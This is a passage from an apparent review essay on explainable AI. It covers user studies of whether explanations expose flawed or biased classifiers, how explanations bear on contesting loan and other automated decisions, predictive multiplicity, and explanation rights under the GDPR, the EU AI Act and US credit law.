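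SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP found the tag very well but had trouble with the bright lines, because it scored whole patches of the image and a small tag fits inside a patch better than a long line does. Only Attri-Net marked the lines in a way people could interpret. The gradient-based methods did poorly, and Guided Backpropagation gave the signal similar weight whether or not the classifier used it.

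Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour. This is encouraging for the first premise and shows that the choice of method matters. But the study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether a radiologist who suspected nothing would have noticed the fault. Its score requires knowing which pixels contain the signal, and so measures the same thing as Adebayo and colleagues' known-signal measure. The comparison is also partly between two different classifiers, because Attri-Net generates its own explanations while the other methods were applied to a standard network. Attri-Net's maps also come from a deep network, so a reader can see what the final step uses but not why the network drew the map that way.

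### Placebo explanations

An explanation can change people's answers just by being present. To control for this, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave some of their 796 online participants random numbers instead of real explanations in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*.

Participants saw explanations of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings and had to choose the one that would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles model looked better in validation but did worse on the New York listings used to test both models. The explanations were identical-looking bar charts of feature importance, generated by SHAP, by ridge or lasso regression (linear methods whose weights people can read directly), or by a random number generator. The "dense"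 data had 19 numerical features, and the "sparse" data had eight more, mostly yes-or-no.

| Explanation | Correct, dense data | Correct, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

On the sparse data, people given SHAP explanations did almost 20 percentage points better than guessing, but only half that much better than the placebo group. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with a useless explanation picked the model with the lower displayed error, although they had been instructed not to. This would have given the right answer in six of the ten sparse examples and five of the ten dense ones, which is very close to the placebo groups' results. On the sparse data, people did worse with the weights of ridge regression than with random numbers, even though those weights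 described the model exactly.

Fel reports that in Colin and colleagues' experiment, people who saw placebo maps, which were unrelated to the classifier, predicted its answers less well than people who saw no maps.

Accurate information can also work as a placebo if it is unrelated to the flaw. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted who would pass the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because few candidates of any kind failed, it was right 93.7% of the time. A model that passed everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

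The researchers divided 83 people into three groups. All of them saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. The second group also saw accuracy figures. The third saw accuracy figures, charts comparing the candidate with others, and profiles of similar candidates with their real exam results. All of this information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

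The third group agreed with 82.6% of the predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups, and trusted the model more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and the share was lower in the groups with more information. Nobody worked out the rule. The experiment shows that a provider can make people more confident in a discriminatory model without telling them anything false. It is not evidence against LIME or SHAP, because the researchers deliberately left out feature importance, which would have exposed the rule.

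### Clinicians with biased advice

Experts might resist such effects better, at least in their own field. In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

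Participants diagnosed two patients without help and then six with a model's advice. The model was systematically biased for three of the six. Half of the participants saw image explanations with the advice. Participants' accuracy without help was 73.0%, and the table shows how it changed with the advice.

| Model's advice | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
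| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The plausible range for the effect runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A useful benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would have recovered only about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased advice.

The explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians surely knew that weak bones do not cause pneumonia, so a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to be the reason they were misled. They may not have recognised what the highlighting meant, or they may have trusted the advice despite it. They were also diagnosing a patient, which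 is a different task from deciding whether a model is fit for use.

Trust alone can make people much less accurate when a model is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The flaws were in the answers rather than in any explanations, and most of the radiologists could have judged these mammograms correctly alone.

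Newer types of explanation have not clearly solved the problem. *Proto-Caps* describes a model that rates lung nodules on attributes radiologists already use and illustrates each rating with a typical example. Six radiologists diagnosed nodules with the model's help. The explanations made them more accurate when the model was right and more likely to misdiagnose when it was wrong. The radiologists said the explanations matched their own diagnostic criteria, which may be why they found them so persuasive. With so few participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

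The evidence on experts is thin in general. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of the studies it covers, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map raised it to 88.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The study tested help with diagnosis, so it provides little evidence on whether experts can detect a flawed model.

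### When people do notice

The most favourable recent result comes from an experiment with explanations that named the flaw. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed a loan model's decisions to 818 people, few of them experts. The standard version of the model recommended loans more readily for men than for women. Each participant saw seven scenarios, including one in which a man and a woman who differed only in sex received different decisions. The first part of the study compared six displays from LIME, SHAP, Anchors and other tools. The researchers gave the displays the same ordering and contribution values where possible, so that differences between the groups would mainly reflect display design.

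People understood the model best with LIME and SHAP, which show each feature's effect explicitly. They understood it least, and perceived less bias, with Anchors and with charts of how the output would change as one feature varies, which leave readers to infer these effects. Across all the displays, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less, mainly because they noticed the bias. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers changed one of the less explicit displays to show the effects explicitly, and people became more likely to perceive bias, though the difference was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

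This result fits the audit argument, but the conditions were favorable. Sex was a named feature, almost everyone has a view on whether it should affect a loan, and the questionnaire included a direct question about discriminating factors. Participants might have noticed the bias even without an explanation, by comparing the two applicants who differed only in sex.

In the same study, Kaufman and colleagues altered the display so that people perceived less bias while still understanding individual decisions well. Trust increased, although the model was as biased as before. A lender that chooses the display can therefore influence how people judge the model without changing any of the numbers.

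People can also find flaws in image classifiers when the model's factors are listed for them. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, worked with classifiers that score a picture on a set of concepts and then base the answer on those scores. For a bird classifier, the concepts might include "beach", "bamboo" and parts of birds. People who knew that the models had learned shortcuts went through the concepts and marked the ones that should not affect the answer.

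Deleting the marked concepts is not enough, because the remaining ones may carry some of the same information, and a model that relied heavily on the background may do badly without it. Enouen and Galhotra therefore retrained the models, giving more weight to pictures that break the pattern, such as a waterbird on grass, and pasting unrelated backgrounds into pictures that follow it. Accuracy on the type of picture the original model handled worst improved by up to 26%.

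The improvement is stronger evidence than a rating of trust, because the models did better on pictures where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. But these people had a list of everything the classifier could use, which a post-hoc explanation of an ordinary network does not provide. They had also been told that there was something to find, as had the participants who used TCAV to reject the flawed dog classifier.

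### Planted flaws and working auditors

Researchers plant flaws so that they know the right answer when scoring participants, but a planted flaw is usually simpler than one a model learns by itself. A tag, for example, occupies one corner of the picture, appears throughout one class and, in the models that Adebayo and colleagues called flawed, determines the answer at least 85% of the time. The hip-fracture network, by contrast, used many variables at once. A real model may also use a shortcut only for some patients, or combine it with genuine signs of disease.

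If people miss a tag that almost completely controls a model, they will probably miss fainter influences too. But finding such a tag does not show that they would notice a slight difference in grain.

The choice of participants makes the failures less conclusive. Of the 200 people who judged the dog classifiers, 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject. The Airbnb, bar exam and loan experiments recruited people online. A professional auditor can spend days on one model, choose which cases to examine, alter the inputs and ask how the data was collected. Most participants had a few minutes and a fixed set of examples. The clinicians were medical experts, but their job was to diagnose patients, and each saw the biased model only three times.

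A closer test would give professional auditors a model with a natural flaw already found by other means, and ask them to find it from explanations. The hip-fracture network would be a good candidate.

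## What an explanation proves about one person's decision

Someone who is refused a loan may have a faithful explanation, recognise the factor it identifies and know that the factor is bad. The fourth premise of the audit argument is that judging the factor this way also supports a judgment about the decision. This premise often fails for individual decisions, because a model can reach the right answer for a bad reason, as the snow classifier did with most of the animals the students saw.

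### Recourse and contestation

An applicant who is refused a loan can seek recourse, which means accepting the refusal as correct and asking what to change, such as paying off a debt, to get approval next time. They can also contest the refusal by arguing that the lender made a mistake and should reverse it. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for both purposes, but a counterfactual that serves one is often useless for the other. For example, telling an applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough gives them a target but no reason to think the refusal was wrong.

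Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse depends on features people can change, while the grounds for contesting a decision often concern features they cannot, such as race or age. Recourse also requires the applicant to trust the lender's model, whereas an applicant who contests a decision opposes the lender, which may not want the error found.

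### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that standard explanation methods provide poor grounds for reversing a decision. They judge decisions by the decision maker's own aims, because people settle most such disputes by negotiation rather than in court. A bank, for example, aims to lend to people who will repay.

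The normatively correct decision is to approve those who will in fact repay and refuse those who will not. Since nobody can observe this in advance, the bank has to rely on probabilities. The epistemically correct decision is to approve a person whose true probability of repaying, given their features, is above the bank's chosen threshold. The actual decision depends on the model's estimate of that probability and on the data in the bank's files, and either may be wrong. In symbols:

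$$d^*=y,\qquad d=\mathbf{1}[\,p(x)>\tau\,],\qquad \hat d=\mathbf{1}[\,\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau\,]$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a person who will repay and 0 for one who will not, $x$ is the person's true features, and $\tilde x$ is the features on file. The true probability is $p$, the model's estimate of it is $\hat p$, and the threshold is $\tau$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1, meaning approval, when the condition in brackets holds, and 0 otherwise.

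Suppose the threshold is 50% and an applicant's true probability of repaying is 70%. If the bank approves the loan and she then loses her job and defaults, the approval was epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. If the model estimates 40% and the bank refuses, the refusal is epistemically incorrect, whatever happens to her job. Freiesleben and colleagues count either error as grounds for contesting a decision. An explanation describes only the model's estimate, $\hat p$, so it cannot by itself reveal either error.

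### Absurd explanations of correct decisions

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people can find a model's errors by comparing its explanation with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues express these intuitions as three rules of thumb and pair each rule with an explanation method that can reveal a conflict with it. For the second rule, they choose LIME because it is widely used, although more direct methods exist.

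| Rule of thumb | Explanation | What a conflict proves if the rule is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very similar people should get the same decision | Counterfactual | The model makes a wrong decision somewhere nearby |
| More of a good thing never hurts | LIME | The model gives a wrong probability somewhere nearby |
| Certain facts are reason enough for a decision | Anchor | The model makes a wrong decision somewhere nearby |

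The main example uses the German Credit dataset, which has records of 1,000 borrowers. A model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344, and the counterfactual explanation was that it would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight. Both explanations look absurd, because asking for more money should not make anyone a better risk.

The refusal could still be right. Suppose the bank requires a 50% probability of repayment, and the applicant's true probability is 40% for the smaller loan and slightly lower for the larger one. The bank should then refuse both. The model's mistake is that it would have approved the larger loan, and an applicant who pointed out the inconsistency would only give the bank a reason to refuse that loan too.

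If two people should get the same decision and the model gives them different ones, one decision is wrong, but the conflict alone does not show which. The rule that similar people should get the same decision also has to be correct for that pair. It can't be correct for every similar pair, because any threshold separates some people just above it from nearly identical people just below.

A conflict with LIME proves even less. In one of the researchers' constructed examples, put here in terms of loans, the true probability of repaying rises steadily from 0% to 100% as a feature goes from 0 to 1. The model's estimate falls from 100% to 0% over the upper half of that range. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME describes the model perfectly, so it reports the opposite of the true direction. The model estimates 80% when the truth is 60%. But both figures are above the 50% threshold, as they are for everyone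 within 0.1 of this applicant, so the model makes no wrong decisions nearby.

The argument is less convincing for the third rule, because the researchers' counterexample involves a person who does not meet the rule's conditions. If a fact is enough for approval and is true of the applicant, a refusal is wrong. But the rule and the refusal already prove this, so the anchor adds nothing. Such rules are also hard to find. Large debts or an unstable job history can outweigh even a very high salary, which many people would consider reason enough to grant a loan.

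The German Credit case shows what can happen but not how often it does. The researchers chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, and their model was a decision tree grown without a depth limit. The tree classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%.

An absurd explanation may still justify reviewing the decision. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and ask only for the weaker kind. But the reviewer would then have to find out how likely the applicant was to repay, which the explanation does not show.

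### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues accept other evidence, starting with disagreement among equally good models. Training a model involves many choices that barely affect its accuracy, such as the random numbers the procedure starts from. Different choices would have given the lender a model about as accurate, which might have approved the same applicant. Researchers call such disagreement predictive multiplicity. An explanation of the lender's model describes only that model, so it can't reveal the disagreement.

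Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, of which 35 approve the applicant and 65 reject. If approval is the epistemically correct decision, 65 models are wrong. If rejection is correct, 35 are wrong. At least 35% are therefore wrong in either case, and this is the estimated lower bound on the chance of an incorrect decision:

$$\Pr(\hat d\neq d)\;\ge\;\min\{\Pr(\hat d=1),\ \Pr(\hat d=0)\}$$

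The bound can never exceed 50%. It assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender's model is effectively a random draw from the same process as the other 100. A lender with good reason to think its model is better than the others could reject the second assumption. The researchers add that whoever draws the models should ignore the applicant's features. The 35% figure is also an estimate from 100 models, so chance alone could shift it by nine or ten percentage points in either direction.

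The 35% is the chance that a randomly drawn model makes a mistake about this applicant, in either direction, not the chance that this refusal is wrong. If refusal is the correct decision, the 35 mistaken models are the ones that would have approved the loan, and the applicant has received the right answer. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. The disagreement between models shows that the lender's method is unreliable for this person, which is a good reason to have someone examine the case, but it doesn't show that the person should have got the loan.

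Agreement does not prove that a decision is correct either, since all 100 models could share the same error. They may also agree because they are too similar. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, recommend reporting the same minority share, which they call the conflict ratio. They tested ways of measuring it on artificial data in which half the cases could be predicted no better than by tossing a coin. When they trained 10,000 decision trees on the same sample, the trees behaved too similarly even on those cases. Just 200 trees trained on random resamples of the data revealed far more disagreement. A lender could therefore report little conflict by training every model on the same data.

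The result also depends on which models count as equally good. Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which had an accuracy of about 78%. A lender could reasonably object that a model with 68% accuracy is not as good.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, measured how often models differ in predicting which prisoners will reoffend, a task for which Catalan prisons have used software since 2009. They trained 78 simple scoring models of nearly equal accuracy and tested them on people released in 2019. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of these people, and two models chosen at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time. The predictions differed mostly for people near the cut-off.

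The models nevertheless gave the features very different weights. Showing that a factor's weight was arbitrary would therefore not show that the decision was arbitrary. But this much agreement may not be typical. Singh and Castillo required every model to treat bad signs as raising the risk and to have similar error rates across groups, which may have made the models more alike. Using American data on reoffending, Frohnapfel and colleagues found that a set of more than two million small decision trees gave conflicting predictions about 52% of people.

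Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score from any of the models, which they call a "built-in appeal". Compared with their basic model, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as reoffenders from 43.0% to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. The policy resolves disagreements between models in the prisoner's favour, but it does not show which model was right about a particular prisoner.

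### Wrong data and missing facts

A person can make a stronger case by proving that the data are wrong. In the small loan model, the lender refuses an applicant with a high income and large debts, who scores 0.40. If the debts belong to someone else with the same name, the correct score is 0.80 and the lender should approve. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a correction like this makes the decision contestable if the model decides correctly, though their proof needs this assumption only for the corrected case. A lender that denied the assumption would be casting doubt on its own model.

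To use this kind of evidence, people have to see the data on file and find out how the model responds to corrected values. An explanation can alert them to an error, but only by luck. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses an applicant, Aisha, because its records give the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would alert her if it mentioned the ratio, but not if it mentioned a longer job history. The bank could more easily show her the record.

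Even with correct data, a model uses only a fixed list of features. A student accused of cheating may have handwritten notes and a version history that the detection software never examined. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if considering them would change the decision. They appeal to the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence, and support it with a theorem that, with the best possible models, using more features never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions.

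As stated, the theorem is guaranteed to hold only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a bank requires a probability of repaying above 80%, and 100 applicants look alike, each with a probability of 82%. The bank approves them all and expects 18 defaults. It then learns that 50 of them have a probability of 90% and the other 50 have a probability of 74%. The bank now refuses the second group, although 37 of them would be expected to repay. With the five expected defaults in the first group, that makes 42 expected wrong decisions instead of 18.

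The bank is still better off by its own standard. An 80% threshold makes sense if a default costs four times as much as turning away a good customer. If each lost customer costs 1 and each default costs 4, the expected cost falls from 72 to 57. The new facts are therefore worth considering, even though the number of errors rises.

The lender rarely has a model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters enough. An explanation can help by showing which missing fact is relevant. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as at high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual explanation, his risk would not be high if he were not vegan. This is plausible, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that often leaves patients with too much iron, so he can argue that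 the usual pattern does not apply to him.

In this example, Yaojun would have refuted the model's apparent reason, but the prediction could still be right because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

### Finding the right counterfactual

Huang and Grote find that counterfactual explanations are unreliable for all three kinds of failure they consider: discrimination, a general pattern that does not fit the individual, and errors in data or computation. This is largely because many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. They discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. To challenge his rejection, Behm needed to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. Perhaps more work experience would also have got him one, and an employer free to choose the explanation could have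 told him only that.

Even with the useful counterfactual, Behm would still have had to show that his illness caused the low score and was irrelevant to the job.

A full check has to test combinations of changes, and the number of combinations grows quickly as features are added. A model might reject a Black woman if she changed only her race or only her sex in the application, but accept her if she changed both. With ten yes-or-no features that an employer may not use, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

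Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them on the model. The limit is needed because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. A case worker with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge would help people decide what to ask, and a short public document about the model could list the features that matter most on average. Huang and Grote acknowledge that this would be costly, and they have not tested it.

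*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) makes a similar proposal, based on a review of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system, such as its outputs, succeeded in 101 of 109, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart does not conclude that obtaining evidence caused the difference, because the cases in which people obtain it probably differ in other ways. The way Stewart classified cases may also have widened the gap. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access to evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and such people probably have stronger cases anyway.

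A person can learn more about the model by querying it further, but not whether they would have repaid the loan. Further queries are most useful when the person already knows the truth, for example that their data is wrong, or when it does not matter whether they would have repaid.

### A forbidden factor in an accurate decision

Repayment may not matter if the lender used a factor it had no right to use. Suppose an applicant learns that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had been white. Huang and Grote argue that this can be enough grounds to contest the refusal, even if race was not the main reason and a smaller change to some other feature would also have led to approval.

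American employment law uses a similar test. In *Bostock*, a 2020 sex discrimination case, the Supreme Court described it as changing "one thing at a time" to see whether the outcome changes, according to National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*. LSD.law's *City of Los Angeles Department of Water v. Manhart* notes that the law protects individuals even when a generalisation about their group is true. In that 1978 case, the Court ruled that a Los Angeles employer had acted illegally by requiring women to pay more into their pensions because women live longer on average.

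An explanation alone can therefore discredit a decision if it shows that a clearly forbidden factor made the difference. This does not contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who set such ethical objections aside and ask only whether a decision serves the lender's own aims. A refusal that depends on race could serve those aims even though the lender had no right to make it.

A feature score for race would prove less than the counterfactual does. Suppose a lender approves scores of 0.5 or more, and its model adds 0.05 for white applicants and subtracts 0.05 for Black ones. A Black applicant who would otherwise score 0.80 gets 0.75 and receives the loan. SHAP would report that race affected the score, but the decision would have been the same without that effect.

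Another Black applicant scores 0.42 and is refused a loan. A white applicant with the same finances would have scored 0.52 and received the loan, so race made the difference. But a model that ignored race would have given both applicants 0.47 and refused them both. The counterfactual shows that the lender should not let the refusal stand, but it does not show that a fair decision would have been to approve the loan.

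The test is also harder to apply when the model uses features associated with race rather than race itself. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) argues that the comparison should account for how a protected characteristic affects a person's other, seemingly neutral features. This requires knowledge of cause and effect that the model does not supply. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes the simpler method of neutralising the features that stand in for a protected characteristic and checking whether the decision changes. This requires only query access to the model, but someone first has to decide which features to neutralise. For example, an applicant who objects to the use of postal codes has to show that they stand in for race and do not simply reflect local house prices, which cannot be established by querying the model.

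## Explanations as legal evidence between opposed parties

People who contest a loan refusal usually have to get the explanation from the lender, which would prefer the refusal to stand, but laws in Europe and the United States require the lender to explain. That could mean describing the factors behind the decision, justifying their use, or only giving enough information to contest the decision. Post-hoc methods can describe the factors but cannot justify using them, because these methods draw only on the model and its data.

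### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law of 2016, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where it allows them, people can usually contest the result, give their own view and demand that a human intervene. They also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The law mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which is not binding, so scholars argued for years over whether a right to one existed. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found no general right and thought the EU's highest court would have to settle the question.

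In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a dispute over the explanation of a credit score. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency objected that the logic was a trade secret. It had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this information did not enable her to understand the score. The agency gave her no further information, but the city council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

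CK went to court again, and the Vienna court noticed that the information the agency had sent her described her credit standing as very good, while the assessment behind the refusal implied that she could not afford €10 a month. The court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's answer included the data the agency had used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

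The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company has to make it concise and intelligible, however complex the system is. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, as a counterfactual explanation does. If the Vienna court confirmed that the score CK received differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency would have to explain the difference.

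The GDPR therefore requires a description, and the Court said its main purpose is to let people contest the decision. The judgment does not require companies to justify the factors they use. Some readings of the law go further. Bordt and colleagues report broad agreement that automated decisions must be justifiable under the GDPR, and official guidance had told companies to say why they considered the data relevant. The Court relied on other parts of that guidance but did not repeat this demand.

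The Vienna court had also asked whether people must be able to check that an explanation is accurate, because otherwise a company could tell them anything. The Court required companies to describe what they actually did, but not to give people the means to verify that description.

The Court's ruling on trade secrets provides a partial substitute, because someone other than the company can see the disputed material even if the person who was refused access cannot. A company that wants to withhold information because it is a trade secret or contains other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a country may not decide the matter in advance.

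### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes on the basis of an AI system's output. It applies to most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessments of creditworthiness, if the decision significantly affects someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Again, this description should help people exercise their rights, but it need not justify the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, so a bank would have to explain a refusal of credit even if it had bought the model from another company.

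The right's start date is less clear. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, it delayed the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses but did not change Article 86, which is in a later chapter. The preamble, published on EUR-Lex, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and attributes the delay to late technical standards and missing national authorities. On a literal reading, people have had the right since August 2026.

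A lender could argue otherwise. The postponed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, so perhaps no system counts as high-risk before December 2027. The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use by then, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The supplier's duty to provide the information needed to interpret a system's output is postponed too, so a bank might owe customers an explanation before it can demand that information from its supplier.

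### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, when Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the notice of refusal to state the specific, principal reasons. A lender cannot write only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that the complexity of an algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. That guidance only interpreted the Act and the regulation, which bind lenders with or without it.

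According to the regulation's official commentary, the lender must disclose the actual reasons, even if their connection with creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The law therefore requires lenders to describe the main factors but not to justify them, and the description can be very uninformative. In the scoring system Winnie Taylor described, people who had just moved in got more points than those who had lived at their address for two years. If that lender refused someone after two years at an address and gave "length of residence" as the reason, few people would guess that moving house would raise the score.

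The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons, and different methods can produce different lists. Lenders may compare an applicant, factor by factor, with the average of all applicants or with the average of those who only just passed. Suppose a lender using the small loan model approves scores of 0.5 or more and refuses someone with a low income and large debts, who scores 0.10. Compared with all applicants, this person loses 0.20 for debt and 0.15 for income, so the lender would list both. The people who only just passed have low incomes and no large debts. Compared with them, the applicant loses 0.40 for debt and nothing for income, so the lender would list only debt.

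### Many defensible explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the two sides have opposing interests, because whoever provides the explanation can choose among many defensible ones. Developers looking for a fault in their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a loan expects the customer to use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to choose one that is hard to contest, and it can do so without lying.

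They demonstrated this on standard datasets and, for the reference data, on a small made-up example:

| What the explaining party chooses | What Bordt and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The method | Four methods gave markedly different accounts of one prediction by one model with 12 features |
| The counterfactual | A common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each borrower in the German Credit data |
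| The model | Two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even where they agreed |
| The reference data | Comparing a person with their own group instead of everyone moved almost all the weight from one feature to another |

An explanation also depends on the method's settings, such as the size of the neighbourhood LIME examines, the number of altered copies it makes, and the distance measure used to find the nearest counterfactual.

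The applicant who scores 0.10 illustrates the effect of the reference data. Compared with other people with large debts, who score 0.25 on average, the applicant falls 0.15 short, entirely because of income. Compared with other people with low incomes, who score 0.30 on average, the applicant falls 0.20 short, entirely because of debt. The lender could report either income or debt as the only reason, and its arithmetic would be correct.

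A company that follows the Court's suggestion and describes how different data would have changed the result can choose which counterfactuals to disclose. With more than 100 available, a lender can mention a longer job history and leave out the feature that would have supported a complaint.

Bordt and colleagues think there is no neutral way to choose among explanation methods, because there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision. They compare the problem to sorting data into groups when nobody has defined the right groups. Researchers can rule out methods whose explanations don't depend on the model, but they cannot show that one of the remaining methods is more correct than another. Even an examiner with the source code and training data would find it hard to say that a lender had chosen the wrong settings for its explanations.

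This conclusion is stronger than the evidence requires. In the small loan model, each comparison answers a different question, and each question has a correct answer. A legislator could decide which question lenders must answer, much as accounting rules specify how companies must value their inventory. The rule need not be the only reasonable one, as long as everyone followed it. It would remove most of the freedom to choose the method, settings and reference data.

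A lender could still train several equally accurate models and use the one whose explanations were easiest to defend. Using the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a person for whom two models made the same prediction. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the first model also worked for the second. On a breast cancer dataset, one model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature and another had no such counterfactuals, although both had similarly low error rates. Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately make explanations look harmless when the model is not.

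Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should test it directly and ignore the provider's explanations. Customers usually do not have that access.

### Checking explanations from outside

Customers could instead pool the decisions and explanations they have received and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculated how many they would need. They treat an explanation as a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model $f$ within some region $R_x$ around the person $x$. For the anchor "large debts", the region is everyone with large debts and the rule is that the lender refuses them. An explanation's error is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong answer:

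$$L(x)=\Pr\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\,\bigm|\,x'\in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditors want to know how many explanations are bad, meaning that their error exceeds a chosen limit. To measure the error of one explanation, they need to see decisions about other people in its region. The difficulty therefore depends on $\lambda$, the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any way of auditing there are a model and a set of explanations that defeat it if the number of people $n$ is too small:

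$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

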